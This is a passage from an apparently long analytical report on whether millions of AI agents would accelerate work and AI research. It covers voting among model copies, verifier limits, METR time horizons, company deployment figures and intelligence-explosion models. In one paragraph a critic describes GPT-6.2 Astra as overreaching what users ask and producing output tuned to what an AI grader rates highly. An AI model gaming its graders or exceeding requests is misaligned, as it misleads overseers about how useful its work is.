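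The benefit of debate between copies may come mainly from reconsidering their answers. In *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) compared copies that debated with copies that only reconsidered their own answers. Reconsidering alone raised scores by as much as 18 points, and debate was never more than 3 points better. Debate also made the copies more alike. On difficult mathematics questions, 30 debating copies had the variety of about 1.8 independent ones, compared with about 6 when each worked alone.

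Mixing different models reduces the correlation less than one might hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different developers.

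A mixed group can also do worse than its best member, because weaker models can outvote a strong one. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best model alone scored 90.5%. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the correct answer, but the vote failed to pick it about 14% of the time.

### When something can check the answer

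A reliable checker changes this, because then only one copy has to succeed. In the 100-question example, at least one of 30 copies would be right on about 91 questions. If each copy has an independent chance p of solving a problem, the chance that at least one of N copies solves it is

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

With p at 1%, 100 copies have a 63% chance and 1,000 have more than a 99.9% chance. Many copies can therefore solve problems that a single copy almost always gets wrong, as long as each has some chance of succeeding.

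*Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (2026) proves that extra attempts can make a correct answer more likely to appear without making it easier to recognise. Identifying it requires a separate check, such as running a program or verifying a mathematical proof by computer. According to *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026), few fields have a check that reliable, and most checks measure a stand-in for correctness, so a wrong answer can still pass.

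When correct answers are rare, even a low rate of false passes can make a test much less reliable. Suppose 1% of attempts are correct, and a test passes all of those along with 1% of the wrong ones. For every 10,000 attempts, the test passes 100 correct answers and 99 wrong ones. An operator who accepts the first answer to pass will be right about half the time, whether there are a thousand copies or a million. If the test passed only 0.1% of wrong answers, the operator would be right 91% of the time.

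Real software tests sometimes pass wrong programs. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) describes work by Stroebl and colleagues (2024), who found that these false passes limit what repeated attempts can achieve, and that the best number of attempts is often small. A better checker may therefore help more than another thousand copies.

### What experiments with teams have found

Much office work consists of many different steps, which a team can divide among its members. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single AI agents with four kinds of team on six sets of tasks, in 260 combinations of model, task and team. The models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, up to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Teams had at most four agents and the same computing budget as a single agent. The table gives the range of results across the four kinds of team, as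 a percentage of the single agent's success rate.

| Task | Success rate of one agent | Change with a team |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% to +81% |
| Web research | 31.8% | −35% to +9% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | −11% to +6% |
| Command-line work | 34.4% | −19% to +2% |
| Fixing software faults | 52.2% | −15% to −2% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | −70% to −39% |

The average change was −0.3%. Teams did well at financial analysis because one agent could study regulation and news while another read company filings and a third examined operations. In Minecraft, each step depended on the one before. A single agent could make an object in three moves by looking up the recipe, putting the materials in place and crafting it. A team had one agent research the recipe, another check supplies that everyone could already see and a third do the crafting, so it used much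 of its budget on messages.

They estimate that extra agents start to lower performance once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. This is only a rough guide, since one kind of team did slightly better than a single agent on office tasks, where the single agent succeeded 63% of the time. The losses on software faults are also uncertain, because each combination attempted only 20 faults.

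The experiment divided a fixed amount of computing among more agents, which matters when applying its results to forecasts of millions of agents. An operator with a large supply of chips can instead give every agent a full budget. This should make teams do better than they did here, although the extra computing costs money.

Some experiments did let total computing grow with the team. Li, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems*, had one to eight copies of a model take turns discussing questions. For one large model, accuracy in abstract algebra was 60.8% with two copies, 72.6% with four and 64.7% with eight. Each figure comes from 17 questions asked three times, so the rise is six answers out of 51 and the later fall is four. A similar rise and fall appeared in other subjects, which makes the pattern more credible than any single figure. The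 pattern also persisted when the researchers added filler to give every team the same amount of text to read, so longer discussions alone don't explain it.

In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, Wu, Liang and Hu (2026) had between 1 and 32 agents build web applications such as an online shop. They treat about eight agents as the efficient size because tokens per agent were lowest there. But total tokens kept rising as they added agents, so a single agent used the fewest. Eight agents would be worth the extra tokens only if they finished sooner or built something better, and this test measured neither.

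The title refers to Fred Brooks's book *The Mythical Man-Month*, known for the claim that adding people to a late software project makes it later. Each new member may need to talk to all the others. Eight agents form 28 pairs, and a million form about 500 billion. A coordinator can replace most of these conversations, but it has to read every agent's reports. If a million agents each sent it 100 tokens, it would receive 100 million, about 100 times as much as the models Amodei described can hold in context. The operator would need layers of managers, as a large company does. With 100 subordinates per manager, three layers would cover a million agents, but every message between top and bottom would have to pass through the managers in between.

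### What copies can do that people cannot

AI workers avoid some of the training and coordination that limit human organisations. If new engineers need six months to learn a company's systems, a company that hires 10,000 of them spends 5,000 person-years on learning. With AI workers, an operator can have one copy learn the systems and then start the others from its saved session. Because those copies share the same knowledge, they also have less to explain to one another than 10,000 strangers would.

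This shared memory takes up space on the chips. In Dean's example, a session with ten times as much text would need ten times as much cache, so each chip could run only 44 sessions instead of 440. The copies need less space if they start from the same saved session, because a chip can store the common part once. What each copy learns afterwards stays in its own session unless it writes a report for the others or the developer uses its work to train the next model. Training could eventually give every copy what was learned from a million jobs, which no company can do for its staff.

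Working continuously also speeds up tasks whose steps must be done in order, which extra copies can't do. A person needs 20 weeks to complete 100 eight-hour days of sequential work, because most of that time is nights and weekends. A copy working nonstop at human speed would finish in 33 days.

These advantages support the view of Genewein and colleagues that a large organisation of AI systems might be more capable than any of its members. They list such organisations as one of four routes from human-level AI to superintelligence. The others are larger systems, new kinds of AI and AI that improves itself, and several could happen at once. Human organisations make the first route plausible. No engineer could design and build an airliner alone, but a company of ordinary engineers can, because they specialise and check one another's work.

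The experiments don't refute this, since most used small teams with simple ways of working together, and many used weak models. But they show that the benefit depends on how well the operator divides and checks the work. Li and colleagues describe a more elaborate system by Qian and colleagues (2025), in which agents pass their work only along set paths. Results improved along an S-shaped curve as the system grew to hundreds or thousands of agents, so the gains eventually levelled off. A thousand agents is still only a thousandth of the workforce Amodei describes.

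## What have the agents at work in 2026 achieved?

Companies that run large fleets of agents began to publish figures on them in 2026. The largest fleet with a published size has about 30,000 agents, far fewer than the millions in the forecasts. At OpenAI, agents complete almost half of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Most of the figures come from companies that sell agents, and the few independent tests have been less favourable.

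### How long a task can an agent finish?

METR's time horizon, which Ord used to compare costs, is the best-known measure of what agents can do. METR gives each agent more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and lets it try each one six times. METR also paid skilled professionals, who had about five years' experience on average, to do most of the tasks. It treats the average time of those who succeeded as the length of the task, then fits a curve to the agent's results, as it explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The curve has the form

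chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/T)ᵇ)

where t is the length of the task, T is the 50% horizon, and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The same curve gives an 80% horizon, which is always much shorter. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists both for recent models, from METR's data as of 6 October 2026, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
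|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 4.9 hours (2.7 to 10.4) | 49 minutes (21 to 105) |
| GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 5.9 hours (3.3 to 13.6) | 66 minutes (32 to 132) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 12.0 hours (5.3 to 60.6) | 70 minutes (27 to 170) |

For Opus 4.6, the two horizons imply that b is about 0.6. The curve therefore predicts success on 60% of six-hour tasks, 81% of one-hour tasks and 95% of five-minute tasks. An employer who could accept only one failure in 20 could give this agent only jobs of about five minutes or less, despite its 12-hour horizon. METR does not publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more very short tasks.

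As in the voting experiments, an agent tends to fail on the same tasks each time. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Running more copies and keeping the best answer would therefore raise its success rate on these tasks to about two-thirds at most, even if a checker could always identify a correct answer.

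METR counts 1,000 unrelated one-hour problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, so running more copies can't lengthen a model's time horizon. A typical long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each fix exposes a new fault that only someone who remembers the earlier ones can understand.

METR's tests are too short to measure the best models reliably. The tasks in its first suite ranged from 1 second to 16 hours, according to METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025). If a model completes most of the longest tasks, METR has little evidence of the task length at which its success rate would fall to half, and a few results can move the estimate by many hours. The interval for Opus 4.6 already ran from 5 to 61 hours. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it warned that values above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

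In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues) updated METR's results with much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models remained weaker at work that requires judgement than at coding, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). One task was to design a new test of AI ability, and METR's staff scored the designs and considered none useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

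### How solid is the trend?

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (METR, 2025) found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster since 2024. In January, METR (2026) used a larger set of tasks and estimated the doubling time since 2023 at 131 days, a little over four months.

METR's estimate of how fast time horizons double has held up better than its estimates of the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, repeated METR's analysis while allowing for error in the human times. Every variation changed the doubling time by less than 10%. But a consistent error in the human times, as large as the typical difference between people, would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The 12-hour horizon for Opus 4.6 could then be anywhere from about 5 to 28 hours.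 Counting people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out, raised the horizons by 28% to 47%.

Equal steps on METR's scale may not be equally hard. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally difficult for AI. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Part of the rapid early growth came from crossing this easy stretch, so growth may not continue at the same rate for tasks that take weeks.

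### Lower success on real work

OpenAI has published the most detailed figures on how well agents perform outside tests. In September, its *Research acceleration* (2026) reported on tasks that its research staff had given to coding agents. The company grouped the tasks by how long a person would probably have taken, and an AI classifier judged whether each had succeeded, leaving out those whose outcome it could not establish. A November follow-up with the same title gave these success rates.

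| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success rates on both kinds of task at least doubled in seven months. Yet METR's curve for Opus 4.6 predicts success rates of about 70% on three-hour tasks and 60% on six-hour tasks. OpenAI had newer models by October.

METR's formula also allows a rough estimate of the horizon on OpenAI's own work. If the two groups of tasks averaged 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the 50% horizon rose from about 50 minutes in March to two and a quarter hours in October, doubling every five months, which is close to METR's pace. The 80% horizon barely moved, from about 13 minutes to 16. These estimates rely on fitting a curve to only two points, and the 80% figures lie far outside the range of the tasks. They therefore support only the broad conclusion that agents became much more likely to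 succeed at long tasks but did not become dependable at short ones.

The writer Ramez Naam makes a similar argument with more of the data in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He puts the 80% horizon on real tasks at around 16 minutes at OpenAI, after allowing for vague instructions and faulty tools, and around nine minutes at Google. He says forecasters infer horizons of several hours for the latest models, 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's.

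Those horizons were inferred from general capability scores, and nobody has measured them directly. The longest measured 80% horizon that Naam cites is four hours, for Claude Mythos Preview, which is 15 times OpenAI's figure and 27 times Google's. METR times professionals who are new to each task, which could explain much of that gap, because Naam notes that a specialist might be up to ten times faster. A job that takes METR's professionals two hours might take 12 minutes at OpenAI, where the staff already know the code.

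The rest probably comes from the work itself. METR's tasks have clear instructions and a program that scores the result, while most jobs involve other people and goals that no program can score. METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when someone judges the whole result rather than just whether it passes the tests.

Naam also argues that the gap is widening, and the almost flat 80% horizon supports this claim. But OpenAI's staff choose which tasks to delegate, and Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026) notes the company's warning that a change in those choices may explain part of the improvement. Success rates could also understate the progress, because people who trust their agents more may give them harder work.

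Agents' success rates vary as much by type of work as by task length. In OpenAI's November figures, agents succeeded on their own in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% of those that involved launching one, and 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that serve models to users. They answered 72% of technical questions successfully but succeeded in only 29% of tasks that involved building the environments in which models are trained and tested, according to iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). A thousand more agents could therefore take over the overnight monitoring of every training run and still leave people to write most of the serving code.

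Epoch AI's trial on its own staff's work, mentioned earlier, is the nearest thing to an independent check, because Epoch AI has no agents to sell. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that six models fell short of the standard for an employee, including the two with the highest scores on Epoch AI's own index of capabilities. Epoch AI is a small research group, so its work isn't typical of most offices.

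### How large are the fleets?

Anthropic reported in September that about 30,000 agents were running at once on one of its internal platforms. If each wrote 100 tokens a second around the clock, together they would write about 260 billion tokens a day, or 1.4% of what Epoch AI estimated OpenAI could generate daily in October 2025. A large developer therefore has enough chips to run many times more agents than any has reported, if it is willing to divert those chips from paying customers.

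Anthropic also said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. This figure does not measure how good the results were. Anthropic's own models made the ratings, so the rise is more informative than the level, though part of the rise could come from a change in how the models rate.

OpenAI measures its agents' running time in *agent-workdays* of eight hours each. Until June 2026, the agents in its research organisation ran for fewer total hours than the people there worked. By mid-August, they were running 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. By October, according to Infobae, they were running 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher per calendar day, 11 times as many as in May.

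The August and October figures are not directly comparable, because one is per working day and the other per calendar day. Agents also run at weekends, so 5.7 agent-workdays per calendar day is about 8 for each day of a five-day working week. On that basis, use grew about two and a half times in two months. The fleet is still modest. A calendar day contains three eight-hour shifts, so 5.7 agent-workdays equal an average of 1.9 agents per researcher running at any moment. Peak use is higher, and iXBT reports that by mid-October more than two-thirds of researchers had run at least four agents at once, and over a tenth had run at least 16. OpenAI counts everyone in its research organisation as a researcher, including project managers and people who build infrastructure.

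An agent-workday measures running time, so it is not equivalent to a human worker. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that the 3.1 figure shows how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. METR finds that agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, which would make an agent-workday worth more than a person's. But many attempts fail, and agents can spend hours on work that nobody would have paid a person to do.

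A survey of 101 OpenAI research staff gives a rough idea of what this running time is worth. OpenAI asked what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. If a team with agents and 60% of its people would do as well as the full team without agents, the agents make each remaining person about 1.7 times as productive (1 ÷ 0.6). That is equivalent to adding two-thirds of a worker for each remaining person. If each researcher uses 8 agent-workdays per working day, one agent-workday is worth about a twelfth of a person's workday.

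This estimate could easily be several times too high or too low. The question was hypothetical, and heavy users account for much of the running time, so the typical researcher probably gets the same benefit from fewer agent-workdays. In another OpenAI poll, 27 of 28 researchers preferred working with the company's newest model to having both a mid-career engineer and a 2024 model. That suggests the agents are worth more than one engineer to each of them. Even so, both answers are far below 8 workers per researcher, the number you get by counting each agent-workday as a human workday.

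Staff at Anthropic gave much higher estimates. Those who used its most capable internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. The estimates came from interviews and informal polls during an 11-week investigation by METR. They are hard to check because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, as METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*.

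### More code, fewer finished products

Studies outside the AI companies suggest that agents increase activity more than they increase finished work. A July 2026 study by He and colleagues covered 802 developers who doubled their number of *pull requests*, or proposed changes to a shared program. Someone still has to review each proposal, and it may fix a fault that an earlier one introduced.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). Amdahl's law can explain this difference. If coding made up 36% of the work behind a release and became 2.8 times as fast, while everything else took as long as before, developers would release 30% more software. The real share is uncertain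 because 180% was the largest effect they found. If it is close to 36%, even instant coding would raise releases by only about 56%.

Flat downloads may mean that the extra releases were minor or that users had no time for more software. In either case, counting releases would overstate what people gained.

In open-ended research, agents have so far done better at the engineering than the science. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8 agents on the questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A second attempt at one of the questions, with GPT-5.6 Sol, went similarly. Two cases are too few for a success rate, and authors may judge a rival answer to their own question harshly, but the result agrees with METR's finding on tasks that require judgement.

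OpenAI has given a similar account of its own models. Its researchers said that people came up with all the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September, and that models helped implement them. Infobae reports that some researchers developed ideas for November's GPT-6.2 Astra in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One of them said his main idea worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers who worked on later stages of training and on safety monitoring still credited people with every idea they named.

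The agents have clearly taken over some routine help. OpenAI's researchers now post fewer questions in a main technical support channel, and one team has stopped holding office hours for colleagues with failing experiments. The number of experiments per active experimenter also reached a record in August, though OpenAI's computing power grew over the same period, so the increase isn't all due to the agents.

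### What holds agents back

Agents still depend on human help during long tasks. OpenAI reported in September that, over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in over half of the four- to eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully. OpenAI did not publish how long the interventions took, so each might have been anything from a one-line correction to an hour of work.

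Supervision time matters greatly for larger fleets. If each agent needed 30 minutes of a person's attention every eight hours, one full-time supervisor could look after 16 agents, about as many as OpenAI's heaviest users run at their peak. A million agents would then need 62,500 supervisors on every shift, or 6,250 if each agent needed only three minutes. For a company with a few thousand researchers, reliability could limit the number of useful agents well before chips did.

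The blogger thezvi wrote in a November review, *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but has great difficulty working out what its user wants. He wrote that it often does more than its user asked for and is very good at producing what an AI grader would rate highly. This is one critic's impression of a new model, backed by mostly negative feedback from other users. If he is right, companies that use AI to grade their agents' work may be overestimating how much of it is useful.

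Clearer instructions help only when the user knows what to write down. METR compares its human testers to new hires or freelancers, because they start without the earlier conversations and unwritten knowledge that an experienced employee has. Agents usually start without them too. An operator could give them access to years of messages and documents, but each extra permission increases the damage an agent can do by mistake.

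Security rules already restrict where the most capable models can work. In August, OpenAI found early evidence that Astra might have critical hacking abilities and confined it to research environments with higher security. The following week, the computing assigned to Astra-class models in the training work that OpenAI analysed fell by 59%. Its researchers moved most of the freed chips to other models, so total use hardly changed.

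Outside the AI companies, adoption has been much slower. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis reported in *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026) that the share of American firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months on an unchanged Census question. If that rate of 6 percentage points a year continued, half of firms would be using AI in about 2031. The figure counts a firm that occasionally drafts a letter with a chatbot the same as one that runs a thousand agents, so it could miss a large increase in use by firms already using AI.

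Large companies are further ahead. McKinsey, a consulting firm, found in *The state of AI in 2026* that 40% of companies with more than $1 billion in revenue were expanding their use of agents, up from 27% a year earlier. But the share of respondents who said AI had affected operating profit stayed at 37%. Some of the newer projects may not have had time to affect profit. Others probably have the same problem as the software developers, who wrote code faster while testing, approval and sales remained as slow as before.

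## Would many AI researchers speed up AI research?

Agents at OpenAI and Anthropic already do much of the routine work of AI research, while people still supply most of the ideas. Once agents can do the whole job, a developer could run far more AI researchers than it now has employees. Their discoveries would let the same chips run even more of them, or better ones. Research would almost certainly go faster. How much faster, and whether the pace would keep rising, depends mainly on two things that nobody has measured well: how quickly software improvements get harder to find, and how well extra researchers can make up for a fixed supply of computing power.

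In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) consider what would happen if AI systems fully automated AI research. In a *software intelligence explosion*, AI progress accelerates because AI systems improve AI software, with no additional chips. Software here includes model designs, training methods, data and the tools built around a model. New chip factories take years to build, but an existing data centre can run better software almost as soon as someone writes it.

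### When progress feeds on itself

Software improvements get harder to find because researchers tend to make the easiest ones first. AI developers have already removed duplicated text from their training data, for example, and can't gain from doing it again. Progress will accelerate only if the AI workforce grows faster than the next improvement gets harder to find.

Economists usually describe this with the formula

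rate of improvement = δ × R^λ × A^(1−β)

A is software efficiency, or how much AI work a chip can do. R is research effort, and δ is a constant. λ is at most 1 and is lower when researchers duplicate one another's work. β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find.

Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of software efficiency, δR^λ/A^β. If AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips, R rises in proportion to A, so the growth rate is proportional to A^(λ−β). It therefore rises as software improves if λ is greater than β. Forecasters write this condition as

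r = λ/β > 1

Roughly, r is the number of times software efficiency doubles when total research effort to date doubles. Progress accelerates if r is above 1 and slows if it is below 1.

Suppose a company's AI researchers take ten months to double its software efficiency, which doubles the number of researchers its chips can run. If r is 1.5, the next doubling takes about 1.6 times (2^(1/1.5)) as much research as the last, and twice as many researchers finish it in 7.9 months. If r is 0.7, the next doubling takes 2.7 times as much research, and the doubled workforce takes 13.5 months. The table assumes the researchers never duplicate one another's work.

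| Round | AI researchers, relative to the start | Months to double efficiency if r = 1.5 | Months to double efficiency if r = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Second | 2 | 7.9 | 13.5 |
| Third | 4 | 6.3 | 18.1 |

If growth continued indefinitely as in the r = 1.5 column, infinitely many doublings would occur within about four years, which is impossible. Genewein and colleagues note that friction and physical limits usually slow such growth into an S-shaped curve long before that point, but nobody knows where this would happen in AI research. Davidson and Houlden's model in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* therefore limits how efficient software can become.

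Progress could still speed up greatly for a while with r below 1. Suppose software efficiency has been doubling every ten months, and a new AI workforce multiplies research effort by ten. The next doubling then takes one month, and if r is 0.7, each later doubling takes about 35% longer than the one before. Efficiency doubles eight times in 28 months, a 256-fold gain, compared with about sevenfold at the old pace. Only after that does a doubling take more than ten months again. This example ignores the computing power that experiments need.

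### Estimates of r

To estimate r, researchers choose a period when research effort and software efficiency both grew steadily, then divide the growth rate of efficiency by that of effort. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, estimates that AI efficiency has grown about 2.5-fold a year and staff at leading developers about 2.4-fold. The ratio of the two growth rates, measured in logarithms, is 1.07.

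Eth and Davidson drew on evidence from several areas of AI and computer science. According to a summary from Forethought, the research organisation that published their report, they found that software had probably improved faster than the research effort behind it had grown, so r was probably above 1. Tadepalli compares their range with estimates from Erdil and colleagues (2024), who studied computer chess, and from Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025).

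| Estimate | Central value of r | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson, several fields | Not given | 1 to 4 |
| Davidson and Houlden, computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Erdil and colleagues, computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Ho and Whitfill, language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill, computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Tadepalli, mainly language models | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

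Most of the central values are above 1, but four of the six ranges extend well below it. Ho and Whitfill conclude that a software intelligence explosion is hard to rule out and that the data on research effort and its results are very poor.

Eth and Davidson measured research effort by the number of researchers, which is a weak measure. Developers were also giving each researcher more computing power during those years. If computing produced part of the improvement, these estimates overstate the researchers' contribution, and r would be lower for a workforce that grew without new chips. The quality of researchers may also have changed. If a field doubles its staff by hiring less experienced people, its research effort less than doubles, and counting researchers makes r look too low.

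Estimates of research results also vary widely. Tadepalli found that those for yearly efficiency growth differed about tenfold. The past average of r may also be a poor guide to its future value, because r will fall if researchers run out of large improvements to find.

### Experiments need chips too

The strongest objection to a software intelligence explosion is that AI researchers need computing power to test their ideas. If a company has a thousand times as many researchers but no more chips, each can run only a thousandth as many experiments.

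How much this matters depends on the *elasticity of substitution*, written σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another. If researchers (L) and computing for experiments (K) start with equal weight, research output is

(½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

When σ is 0, the scarcer input limits output. When σ is 1, the formula becomes the square root of K × L. We calculated the effect of having a thousand times more researchers with the same amount of computing for experiments.

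| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | Research output with 1,000 times more researchers | Limit with unlimited researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No change | No change |
| 0.5 | 2 times | 2 times |
| 0.83 | 10 times | 32 times |
| 1 | 32 times | None |
| 2.58 | 330 times | None |
| Perfect substitutes | 500 times | None |

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out what this means for the feedback loop. If σ is above 1, r only has to exceed 1 for progress to keep accelerating. If σ is exactly 1, each doubling of the AI workforce adds only half a doubling of research effort, so r has to exceed 2, which is higher than any of its central estimates. If σ is below 1, the shortage of computing eventually stops research effort from growing. Progress would then keep accelerating only if a fixed number of human researchers could sustain the acceleration,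 which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

They also tried to measure σ from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay over that period. If computing can easily substitute for researchers, the companies should have bought much more of it per researcher. The companies did, and this first version of the analysis gives a σ of 2.58.

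The second version assumes that researchers need experiments close to the size of the company's largest models. Those experiments became more expensive as the models grew, even though each calculation became cheaper. This version gives a σ of −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but the result is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without more large experiments.

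Neither result deserves much confidence. Both come from only 27 observations, one per company per year, and the staff numbers include people who don't do research. Whitfill and Wu also had no direct data on research computing for most years, so they assumed it was always a third of the computing used for training, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. In the second version, this assumption keeps the number of large experiments a company could run constant, so the estimate depends entirely on how its staff grew.

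They report that both results hold under other assumptions. But when they calculated the price of computing differently, the first estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89. They call this qualitatively similar, even though their own conditions for an explosion change when σ falls below 1.

### Smaller and smarter experiments

Davidson considered this objection in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), which he calls a "rough research note". He shows that if ρ is −0.2 (a σ of about 0.83), even an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would speed up software progress only about 30-fold. That limit would still allow a month's progress in a day.

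The formula is also unreliable far from the conditions it was fitted to. Suppose a company has today's AI researchers but only an abacus for its experiments, and the formula gives researchers and computing equal weight. With the same ρ, replacing the abacus with every AI chip in the world would speed up research at most 32-fold, which is absurdly low. The true relationship must change with the balance between researchers and computing, and a thousandfold increase in researchers would push that balance far beyond anything in the data.

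Better researchers could also get more from the same chips by designing experiments more carefully, stopping unpromising ones sooner and avoiding those with predictable results. Forethought points out that better algorithms have also made experiments more efficient. If a new algorithm halves the computing needed to train a test model, the same chips can train twice as many.

Better algorithms let researchers run tests with less compute, but this helps less if they have to test their ideas at close to full size. Developers also use better algorithms to make their largest models more capable. Whitfill and Wu note that if tests and the largest models become more efficient at the same rate, the number of full-size experiments a company can run stays the same.

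Small experiments would avoid the problem if their results reliably predicted what happens in large models. A company could run a thousand experiments at a thousandth of full size with the computing needed for one full-size experiment. But Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, in which University of Chicago researchers reviewed past advances, found that the largest ones needed a great deal of computing to develop and test.

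Scale also affects how useful an improvement is. Tadepalli cites work by Gundlach and colleagues (2025) that accounts for a 6,930-fold gain in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Changes that help more in larger training runs contributed a factor of 2,700, and changes that don't depend on scale contributed a factor of only about 2.6. If only gains of the second kind continued on a fixed stock of chips, r would be about 0.1. This is a very pessimistic assumption, because researchers could still find new methods that suit the large computers they already have. But much of the past progress that makes r look high may have depended on computers getting bigger.

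### Agents and experiments compete for the same chips

In the examples so far, computing power for experiments stays fixed. In practice, a company without new chips has to take computing power from its experiments to run more AI researchers.

Suppose a lab uses 10% of its research chips for agents and 90% for experiments, and the two start with equal weight in the formula. Moving to an even split gives it five times as many agents and 44% less computing for experiments. If σ is 1, research output rises by 67%. If σ is 0.5, output doesn't rise at all, because the loss of experiments cancels out the gain from the extra agents. In that case, output would be highest with 25% of the chips used for agents, which would raise it by 25%.

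OpenAI has started to make this trade. In July 2026, it reported that the share of its research computing used to run coding agents internally had grown 100-fold in six months. It didn't publish the share itself, so the agents might still use only a small part of the total. But it evidently believed the extra agents were worth more than the experiments it could have run instead.

Training a new model also takes time. If a training run lasts 100 days, a larger workforce can't find out sooner how the finished model performs. Forethought suggests that better algorithms could shorten these runs. With algorithms twice as efficient, a developer could train an equally capable model in 50 days or use the full 100 days to train a better one. Because it can't use the same gain for both, long training runs would slow the feedback loop, though not necessarily stop it.

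### More copies or better ones

The standard formula treats research effort as a single quantity, so enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. Tadepalli finds this implausible because it implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

His model divides research into tasks and separates two kinds of progress. *Capability* is the share of tasks that AI can do, and *efficiency* is how much of that work each chip can do. Both have to improve quickly for progress to keep accelerating. If only efficiency improves, the tasks left to people limit the overall pace, as in Amdahl's law. If only capability improves, a fixed amount of AI labour has to cover more and more tasks.

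Each kind of progress has its own r, which has to exceed 1. For efficiency, Tadepalli's central estimate is the 1.07 given earlier. For capability, he combines the growth of METR's time horizons with the lengths of METR's tasks and estimates that each doubling of the time horizon lets AI take over about 60% of the work left to people. After removing the part of this growth that came from larger training runs, he gets an r of 3.45.

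He then drew 200,000 random combinations of his inputs from the ranges the evidence allows. Both values exceeded 1 in 49% of them. He stresses that the data are too weak to treat this figure as the probability of a software intelligence explosion. More informatively, efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80% of combinations. An explosion occurred in 85% of the fifth of combinations with the fastest efficiency progress and in none of the slowest fifth.

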